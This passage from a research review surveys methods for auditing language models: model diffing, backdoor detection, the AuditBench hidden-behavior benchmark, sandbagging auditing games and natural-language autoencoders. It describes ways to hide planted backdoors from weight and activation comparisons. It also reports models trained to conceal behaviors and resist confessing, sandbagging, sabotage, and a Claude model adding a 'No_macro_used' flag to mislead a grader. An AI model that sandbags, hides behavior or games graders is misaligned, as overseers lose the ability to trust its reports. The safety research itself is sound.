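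A standard crosscoder tends to miss narrow changes because it can use only a few dictionary entries at a time, and using them for common features that the models share reduces its total error most. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) therefore reserve 80 percent of the dictionary for entries that are not shared, and train these to predict the difference h_new − h_old. They also have each model answer 100,000 prompts and run all the answers through both models, because the effects of fine-tuning are concentrated in the answers.

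Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten fine-tuned models. Two had learned false facts, one concealed the word "gold", one had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and six had learned to give harmful advice. For each model, they examined the three most one-sided entries. A method succeeded if strengthening or weakening one of these entries changed the relevant behavior and the texts that activated the entry fit that behavior. The new method succeeded on all ten models, and the best rival crosscoder succeeded on six. The crosscoder's training data normally included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor might not have, but leaving it out didn't qualitatively change the results.

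Some of these entries also worked in the original models. Adding one direction made an original model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a false claim from the fine-tuning documents. Adding another made an original model give harmful advice. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the original model already had this capability but normally did not use it. So model diffing may reveal a mechanism that fine-tuning strengthened rather than created.

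To check for false alarms, they applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the unshared entries had R values between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a meaningful effect on behavior. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy because identical models produce identical activations on any text. Comparing models with harmless differences would be a harder test. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. They recommend treating every supposedly exclusive feature as a hypothesis to test further.

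Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures, whose activations cannot be subtracted directly. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary into entries for one model, entries for the other and shared entries. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a direction for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. Changing the strength of the Qwen direction turned censorship of sensitive topics on or off. They also compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a direction in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled whether the model refused to reproduce copyrighted text.

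No one specified politics or copyright as targets for the crosscoder. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the divided dictionary, which forces some entries to be exclusive, recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because they think missing a feature is worse than a false alarm in a safety audit.

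### Reading only the outputs

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could find differences between two models by reading only their answers. They gave both models the same 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model describe how each pair of answers differed. They then grouped similar descriptions and had a language model summarize each group. They compared this approach with a method that runs the answers through a third model and uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

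The two methods predicted differences on new prompts about equally well, and graders found their results about equally interesting. Both detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice promoted harmful actions. Only the language model detected that the fine-tuned model's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Both methods also found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, 0.7 percent of the stable version's answers contained tables, compared with 13.9 percent of the preview version's.

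The sparse autoencoder method also used only the compared models' outputs, so this doesn't show that looking inside those models is unnecessary. Neither method detected one fine-tuned model's assumption that its users were female, because the assumption never appeared in its answers to these prompts. Both methods would also miss the change in any new version that gave the same answers as the old one for a different reason.

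### Backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary text

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model and compared weight, activation and output differences on each. One backdoor made the model bring up whales when the prompt contained a fixed tag. They ranked 72,558 words by how strongly each method pointed to them, and recorded the best rank of any word that described the backdoor's behavior.

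Their best method takes the weight matrices through which each layer adds to the model's activations, and subtracts one version's matrices from the other's. It then finds the directions in which the matrices changed most and estimates which words those directions would promote in the output. It ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests.

To create harder cases, Petrowitsch and colleagues penalized the models during training for giving the telltale words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger. They also hid the whale backdoor from the weight comparison in two ways. In the first, they reordered and rescaled the units inside each layer, which does not change what the model computes. The method does not examine the matrices that read the activations, so in the second they trained only those. The table gives the best rank of a whale-related word.

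| Version of the whale backdoor | Weight difference | Activation difference | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Penalized for whale words without the trigger | 1 | 368 | about 8,600 |
| Units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the reading matrices trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Activation differences and Diff Mining can detect a backdoor only if it leaves a trace on ordinary text. The weight comparison doesn't need such a trace, but it can show a very large difference between two models that compute the same thing. Using both kinds of method would catch all four versions in the table, but an attacker could combine the evasions. The penalty was a severe test because it targeted the same words that Petrowitsch and colleagues used for scoring. An attacker who didn't know what an auditor would look for might miss other words that reveal the backdoor.

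They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests if they contained the word "BadMagic". In one version of it, the weight comparison ranked a refusal word first, but refusal words ranked just as high for the control, which had learned to refuse these requests. The comparison therefore showed that the training involved refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

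### Changes from ordinary training

In all these backdoored models, between 20 and 50 percent of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that if the share were small, the largest weight changes would mostly reflect the legitimate training. Similarly, even the most diluted mixtures in the Diff Mining experiment were one-third fine-tuning text.

An unwanted mechanism could instead develop gradually from many different examples, none of which is about the resulting behavior. Suppose training adds 1,000 equally strong changes to the average activations, all at right angles to one another. The total difference is then about 32 (√1,000) times as long as a single change, and each change accounts for only a thousandth of the total's squared length. The words that best match the total may not describe any of the individual changes. A mechanism that operates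 only in rare situations might add nothing to the average.

Methods built around the original model can also fail when the new version differs greatly from it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied an autoencoder trained on Qwen2.5-7B to a coding model made by training Qwen2.5-7B further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens. The autoencoder had worked well on lightly fine-tuned versions, but it reconstructed the coding model's activations too poorly to be usable.

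The comparison of the two Gemini versions is closer to the case of an ordinary update, but it mostly found differences in format and style. Kempf and colleagues point out that their evaluation covers only the differences a method reports, so it can't measure how many the method missed. High scores on narrowly fine-tuned models are therefore weak evidence that model diffing would find a dangerous mechanism that arose in ordinary training.

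### What cancels out and what remains

These methods found chocolate and the Chinese Communist Party without anyone having to name them in advance, so in that respect model diffing avoids the list of rival explanations. But more training always changes a model, so rejecting the null hypothesis that nothing has changed gives no reason for alarm. An auditor still has to find out what changed and whether it matters.

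The subtraction also cancels any unwanted mechanism that both versions share. If one comparison misses a change, that change becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Other baselines are possible. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* uses a model from another developer, which helps if that model lacks the unwanted mechanism. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a benign model until its activations match those of the suspect model, then looking for prompts on which the two still differ. This doesn't require knowing the trigger or the hidden behavior, but it does require a model already believed to be benign.

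The list of remaining differences can be long. The dictionary for Llama and Qwen had 131,072 entries, and reserving 5 percent of them for exclusive features leaves roughly 6,500 to examine. Diff Mining's list is shorter, but for the whale backdoor it began with "whale", "wh", "he", "whipped" and "whisper". An auditor might well suspect a problem if the model was supposed to be a general assistant, but Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that a model legitimately fine-tuned to talk about whales would produce similar words.

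A language model can review the list, but it may miss the important item. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues translated activation differences into sentences, most descriptions began with a format, such as a blog-style article, and only some mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning. The language model that summarized the descriptions identified the format as the main change and usually left out the harmful advice.

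## Open-ended audits for hidden behavior

A list of changed words or features becomes a finding only when someone interprets it, and that interpretation is most of the work in an open-ended audit. The auditor starts without a particular suspicion, examines the model with whatever tools are available, and forms and tests hypotheses along the way. The auditor tries to produce a description, such as "this model flatters its users", rather than just report that a case is unusual, as a detector does. This still involves listing possible explanations, but the auditor does so after seeing some of the evidence.

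Each new hypothesis takes one explanation out of the catch-all and gives it consequences the auditor can check. Explanations that never occur to the auditor stay in the catch-all. The situations an auditor can anticipate therefore limit what an audit finds, as Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4 for flattery, hidden goals and similar problems. Anthropic has also built investigator agents, language models that use a set of tools to carry out audits.

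### One audit from start to finish

To compare such tools, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, implanted hidden behaviors in models and had an investigator agent look for them. One model expressed skepticism about AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behavior in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16. A successful audit went roughly as follows:

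1. The tool ran 50 general prompts through the model and used the sparse autoencoder to turn one layer's activations into features, each with a short description.
2. A filter discarded features that concerned only syntax, and positions in the text where the active features had no common theme.
3. The remaining list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government.
4. The agent guessed that the model might have unusual opinions about AI policy.
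5. It questioned the model about policy until the answers showed a bias against regulation that was specific to AI.
6. It included this bias in its final list of guesses.

The features suggested a topic, but the agent still had to think of a behavior and test it in conversation. Other tools did better on this model. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs. Two tools that used only the model's outputs led to success in 15.

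Sheshadri and colleagues had also tuned their tools on 12 of the benchmark's models, including this one. They chose the threshold for the sparse autoencoder's filter by checking which setting produced the most evidence of behaviors they already knew about. The rise from 1 run to 8 may therefore overstate how much the tool would help with a behavior its designers didn't know about.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

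AuditBench implants 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, such as inventing citations about AI safety, subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and steering users toward emotional attachment. It implants each behavior in two ways. One is to fine-tune the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other is to train it on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which an assistant called PRISM-4 showed the behavior, and then tell the model that it is PRISM-4.

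Many of these models confessed to their hidden behavior when asked. Before any training against confessing, models that had learned the behavior from documents confessed on about 51 percent of test prompts, and models that had learned it from conversations confessed on about 9 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to reduce these rates. Both began by telling a different language model to play PRISM-4 with the hidden behavior and pressing it to confess. The weaker method trained the AuditBench model on the other model's answers, with the confessions edited out. The stronger method also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining the 14 behaviors with two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gives 56 models.

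The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5 and, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, keeps a research log and a running list of possible behaviors. After writing 25,000 tokens, it reduces the list to ten guesses, and a language model judges whether any of them matches the implanted behavior. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always chat with the model and set the model's instructions.

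Three of the tools also come in a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs and returns all the results at once. The table gives success rates over all 56 models.

| Added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The model continues pieces of raw text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
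| Scaffolded user sampling | The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The model continues an answer whose first words are already written | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | The agent writes each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Another auditing agent supplies summaries of its conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool shifts the model's activations toward those of honest answers | 22.3% |

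Text completion worked best on models that had learned from documents, probably because continuing raw text resembles their training. Its success rate was 86.6 percent on those with the weaker training against confessions and 82.6 percent on those with the stronger. Models that had learned from documents make up half the benchmark, and the overall rate was 58.0 percent, so the rate on models that had learned from conversations was only about 31 percent.

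The effect of white-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, also depended on how the model was trained. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessions, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training against confessions, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

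The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

No white-box tool helped the auditing agent with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Most of these tools examined activations on a fixed set of general prompts, which may never have triggered the mechanism. User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, worked much better. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies, and identified the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how it was implanted.

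*Pando* (2026) warns that a white-box tool may help simply by leading to better questions, rather than by providing information from inside the model. It recommends comparing the tool with a black-box method, which uses only inputs and outputs, on the same budget. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools did better than every white-box tool.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviors. They trained it on hundreds of models with known behaviors, then applied it to new ones. On an earlier version of AuditBench, an agent with this add-on succeeded 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool.

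They also tried the add-on on a model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models. It reported 16 of these behaviors but never identified the goal behind them all, which was to get high scores from reward models. An auditor could therefore have a long list of correct findings and still not know their common cause.

### Evidence without the right hypothesis

A tool can produce good evidence that the agent then fails to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. To measure a tool's output separately from the agent's performance, they gave a language model the output and a description of the hidden behavior, and asked whether the output was evidence of the behavior. Answering that question is much easier than thinking of the behavior without a description.

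When given an impossible programming problem, one AuditBench model hard-codes the answers to the test cases and presents the result as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder found a directly relevant feature, for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't check whether the model was hard-coding answers. The feature could support that hypothesis only if an agent thought of it. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agents mistook this for flattery.

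Agents also used some tools too little. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never tried it. Other tools distracted them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. They identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone, but concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led agents to investigate the wrong behaviors.

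A person can sometimes find what an automated auditor's summaries miss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. Its summary reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but when it combined the notes, this evidence was lost among many milder faults. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours.

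Once an auditor has a hypothesis, they may be able to test it without finding the situation that triggers the behavior. Kane and colleagues fine-tune a small fraction of a model's adjustable weights on examples of the suspected behavior. A model that already has the hidden behavior should learn to show it more readily than one that doesn't.

This worked on seven models from AuditBench's smaller series, even though the examples were only related to the hidden behavior, so an auditor's guess may only need to be close. For the model skeptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed safety checks and urged rapid release of new AI systems. But Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method misses a behavior or raises a false alarm. Auditors also need a separate set of examples for each candidate behavior.

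### The sandbagging game

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. A model that sandbags well gives the same wrong answers as a weaker model, but for a different reason. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest over such models between two teams of three or four people. The UK's AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI organized the contest.

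The red team prepared five models and could give any of them odd habits to confuse the blue team. Two of the models did badly unless the input contained a password, which the red team could use to prove that the models had the ability. The blue team did not know which two. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, followed by 80 more in which it could also fine-tune the models. For comparison, it had a small model that it knew to be benign. The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

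| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a weaker model on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on computer-security challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of the small comparison model, with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

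The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Guessing by coin toss would get two or fewer right half the time, so these totals are weak evidence of the methods' error rates. The rules may also have encouraged extreme probabilities, because to win, the team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 percent or more for every sandbagger and at 50 percent or less for every benign model.

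The blue team's specific mistakes are more informative. After the first phase, it called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". It distrusted Yew, which was the trusted comparison model in disguise. Extra layers made Yew look larger, so the team expected it to do better and found its ordinary errors suspicious. The team was using a wrong baseline for how a model of that size normally performs.

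Probes trained to recognize deception in a model's activations gave Cedar high scores in the first phase. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on their scores. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer was more useful. It greatly improved Cedar's performance, which exposed its sandbagging in the second phase. It would have exposed Oak too, but the blue team ran out of time to try it on the security challenges. The same training also raised Baobab's score on one test by 10 percentage points, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

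Training can therefore remove sandbagging more reliably than auditors can detect it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

The blue team had this much trouble even though it knew which behavior to look for. In *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Taylor and Bloom distinguish the blue team's task, weighing evidence about one hypothesis, from finding the right hypothesis among many. AuditBench tests the second task, but it includes no benign models, which would reveal false alarms.

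### What the games cannot measure

The agent in AuditBench knows that something is hidden, because its instructions say to find the implanted behavior. It can also make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to decide when to stop looking.

As with planted backdoors, the designers of an auditing game have to think of a behavior before they can implant it. In AuditBench, language models also wrote the demonstrations and judged the guesses. Every correct answer is therefore a behavior that people have thought of and that current models can describe. A high success rate would show that agents can find such behaviors, but it would be weaker evidence that they can find one nobody has thought of.

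A correct finding also gets no credit if it isn't in the answer key, and AuditBench once contained an example. Sheshadri and colleagues later checked 11,060 audit transcripts and found that some models finished their own answer and then wrote the user's next message. This happened in about 20 percent of the transcripts, almost always with models that had the stronger training against confessions. The cause was an error in the training data, which included users' messages among the examples to imitate. The judge would have counted a correct report of this behavior as wrong.

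Sheshadri and colleagues found the problem by having a language model search the transcripts for any behavior other than the implanted one. They then corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the audits. The discovery is modest evidence that an open-ended search can find something its designers had not thought of, although the behavior was common and easy to notice.

The scoring also concerns the model's behavior, not the mechanisms that produce it. Barez and colleagues note that an agent that relies on behavior alone does not explain the model's internal mechanisms, though its account may predict what the model will do in new situations. Such an agent would miss a changed mechanism that left the answers the same, as would a comparison of outputs.

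Implanted behaviors may also be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training, because narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviors would help as much with natural ones.

### Why the designers use them anyway

Measuring whether an audit succeeded requires knowing the right answer, and implanting a behavior is a direct way to know it. Earlier auditing games relied on human teams. In one that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, three of four teams found a hidden objective, but people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. An agent can repeat the same audit 16 times with each set of tools, so researchers can compare the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like a future model with a real hidden behavior,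 so they varied the training. They also recommend testing every tool on many kinds of model.

Taylor and Bloom suggest judging such games by the evidence they provide about each method. They don't know whether real sandbaggers would be easier or harder to catch than theirs. A real one might have to reason about when to underperform, which could expose it, but it might also adapt to attempts to catch it. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate a detection rate because they had only ten models, including five from a practice round, and one blue team. But results from one model can be enough to show that a method is unreliable, as the results from Cedar did for reading transcripts.

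## Reading internal states as text, and whether this reveals causes

The agents in AuditBench sometimes had good evidence of a hidden behavior but never thought of the behavior itself. A tool that describes a model's internal state in sentences might suggest the missing hypothesis. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed such a tool at Anthropic, the natural-language autoencoder, and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Other researchers have used it to describe the differences between two models in words.

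### From activations to text and back

The autoencoder consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations h of one layer at one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activations. Both learn by reducing the average reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖². Anthropic judges a description by how accurately the activations can be reconstructed from it. As its paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what an activation really encodes.

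Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes many snippets of text. The verbalizer learns to write a snippet's summary from the activations at its last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce those activations from the summary.
2. The verbalizer describes new activations, and reinforcement learning rewards it for descriptions that give a small reconstruction error. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it learned in the first stage.

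The usual measure of success is the share of variance that the reconstructions recover:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean of the activations. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the share is 0.7. The first stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

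A verbalizer seems to avoid a fixed list of features because it can combine ordinary words into a description that nobody prepared, whereas a sparse autoencoder can express activations only as a combination of its dictionary entries. A verbalizer also doesn't need a question, unlike an activation oracle, whose user has to suspect something before asking about it.

However, a description can be unreadable or false and still give a low reconstruction error. In some early runs without the first stage, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The readable English therefore depends on another model's summaries, which may also influence what the verbalizer mentions.

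### What the descriptions turned up in audits

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one Russian case, text descriptions of the model's internal states mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian after Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions didn't mention faulty data, but their persistent references to Russian led the researchers to suspect that some fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

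Other cases are closer to the problem of an acceptable output with an unacceptable reason. Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". According to the descriptions, the variable was meant to mislead a grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that Anthropic found something similar while training Claude Opus 4.8. The model appeared to reason about a grader when neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading.

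Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to an agent auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited supposed biases of reward models. The agent could discover that the model internally represented its behavior as exploiting documented biases, even without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The result depended on the layer, though. Text from an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while text from one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through named only individual biases.

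The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description included a source that does not appear in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens, treat them as hypotheses and check them by other methods.

Adam Karvonen and colleagues question how much the autoencoder contributes even to finding hypotheses. In *Would this change your answer?*, they described four behaviors from the original case studies, without the causes, to two earlier Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. For each behavior, each model named the published cause in its first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. People who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still,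 the case studies are weak evidence that the autoencoder can suggest an explanation nobody would otherwise have thought of. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can nearly always guess roughly the right cause within 10 to 100 attempts. If so, an auditor would mostly need help deciding which guess is right.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

The main experiment in their August 2026 paper tests whether activation-reading tools give that help. An automated investigator collected thousands of unexpected behaviors that nobody had implanted, and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. For example, in 26 of 30 answers, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The parameter names "max" and "min" caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 answers after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

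Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they used edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by at most 15. A second agent estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always saw the transcript, and in some conditions it could also call one tool up to five times. The table gives AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, with three models as the agent.

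| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript. Allowing more calls didn't help, and the tools did no better on a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

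The tools did affect the agents' predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, the Opus agent more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that didn't.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the behavior and the part of the prompt that caused it, but they almost never stated the causal link. A language model judge found a description stating it for only three of the 479 edits that changed a behavior, or 0.6 percent. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

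These results are much worse than those from some audits of fine-tuned models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an implanted behavior often shows up in the activations as something absent from the prompt, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural behavior is usually in the prompt, so a description of the activations that mentions it looks like an ordinary description of the prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues name several limits. They excluded tools that intervene, because changing the prompt would run the experiment the agent had to predict, and changing the activations would approximate it. Their results therefore don't cover steering. They also don't show the best a read-only method could do, because all three tools read activations, and a method that traces the model's weights or circuits might do better. The test covers only causes that a clean edit to the prompt can reveal, but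 auditors most need these tools when no such edit exists, for example to find out whether an unstated suspicion of being tested drove a behavior. Failure on the easier cases is a bad sign for these harder ones, but it doesn't prove that the tools would fail there too.

The causes in this study are also features of the prompt, such as a parameter's name. Knowing that the name matters does not explain the internal mechanism by which it acts.

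### Information that doesn't reach the text

Karvonen and colleagues could not tell whether the activations lack causal information or the tools fail to report it. Bazzani and Mossing's experiments from November 2026 show that descriptions of activations can at least reveal some things a model does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. In another test, Qwen invented information because a program it needed was broken. Some descriptions of its activations then contained phrases such as "mock license records".

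The autoencoder made less progress in revealing causes. Bazzani and Mossing showed 30 multiple-choice questions to Qwen, each with a black square beside the correct answer, and then one question with the square beside a wrong answer. If Qwen got that last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed. A judge had to predict whether the answer would change from a description of Qwen's activations at the square.

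Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Changes that helped on most other tests, such as reading many layers at once and rewarding true claims, didn't help here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found evidence against that explanation in a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused an answer. The autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little of this information. In this case, the activations contained the information and the translation into text lost most of it. But the probe tested for only one thing, which someone had to specify in advance.

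More training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even as the reconstructions kept improving. The verbalizer has limited space, so it may learn to leave out information that matters to an auditor but contributes little to reconstruction.

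### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective itself allows this failure. Suppose a description contains two claims: that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the state from the first claim alone. If removing the second claim, which is the explanation, leaves the reconstruction unchanged, the objective does not reward including it. It also does not favor that explanation over a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

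Denamganaï proves a more general version of this point. If the verbalizer consistently swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive", and the reconstructor swaps them back before doing anything else, every reconstruction stays the same. But a person reading the descriptions would believe the opposite of the truth, and no reconstruction score, however high, can rule this out.

Nobody has shown that released autoencoders swap words in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is evidence against a hidden code. But Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes in small synthetic tests, where the reconstructor relied on false wording. Dingeto also changed individual claims in descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, and the reconstruction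 detectably depended on only about 2 percent of the specific claims. The test was insensitive, so the true share is probably higher, but the verbalizer may still incur very little penalty for many false details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting a true claim harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The effect was noisy, and they measured it only for claims about the input text, not for claims about what the model was doing with it. False claims also helped more when they were related to the text. Šekrst and Geld take this to suggest that the score rewards claims for being close to the right subject rather than for being true.

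Denamganaï's experiments fit this account. Monitors that read the descriptions could identify which conversation an activation came from, but they did much worse at telling a true account of the conversation from similar false ones. On a scale where 0 percent is the result with shuffled evidence and 100 percent is a perfect ranking, a language model reading the descriptions scored 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. The same model scored 92 to 100 percent when it read the transcript.

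An auditor can check claims about a conversation against the transcript, but claims about a model's beliefs are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used text descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's internal states to look for signs that it recognized safety and ability tests as tests. On 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions suggested this in more than 5 percent of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned it. This rate rose when the researchers steered the model's activations toward awareness of testing and fell when they steered them away from it. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

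Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes these tests from ordinary use. But the state might represent the artificial wording of the prompts or the format of a benchmark, and it would still respond to the same changes. The evidence doesn't distinguish a belief about being tested from these explanations, or from others that nobody has proposed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend confirming descriptions by independent methods, but Šekrst and Geld point out that such methods are often missing for the behaviors the tool is supposed to detect.

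### Changing a description to change an answer

The original paper's interventions are better evidence than the reconstruction score, because they test whether a description refers to something that affects the model's behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit a description, reconstruct activations from both versions, and compute

Δ = (reconstruction from the edited text) − (reconstruction from the original text)

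They then add a multiple of Δ to the activations of the model under study and see what it writes.

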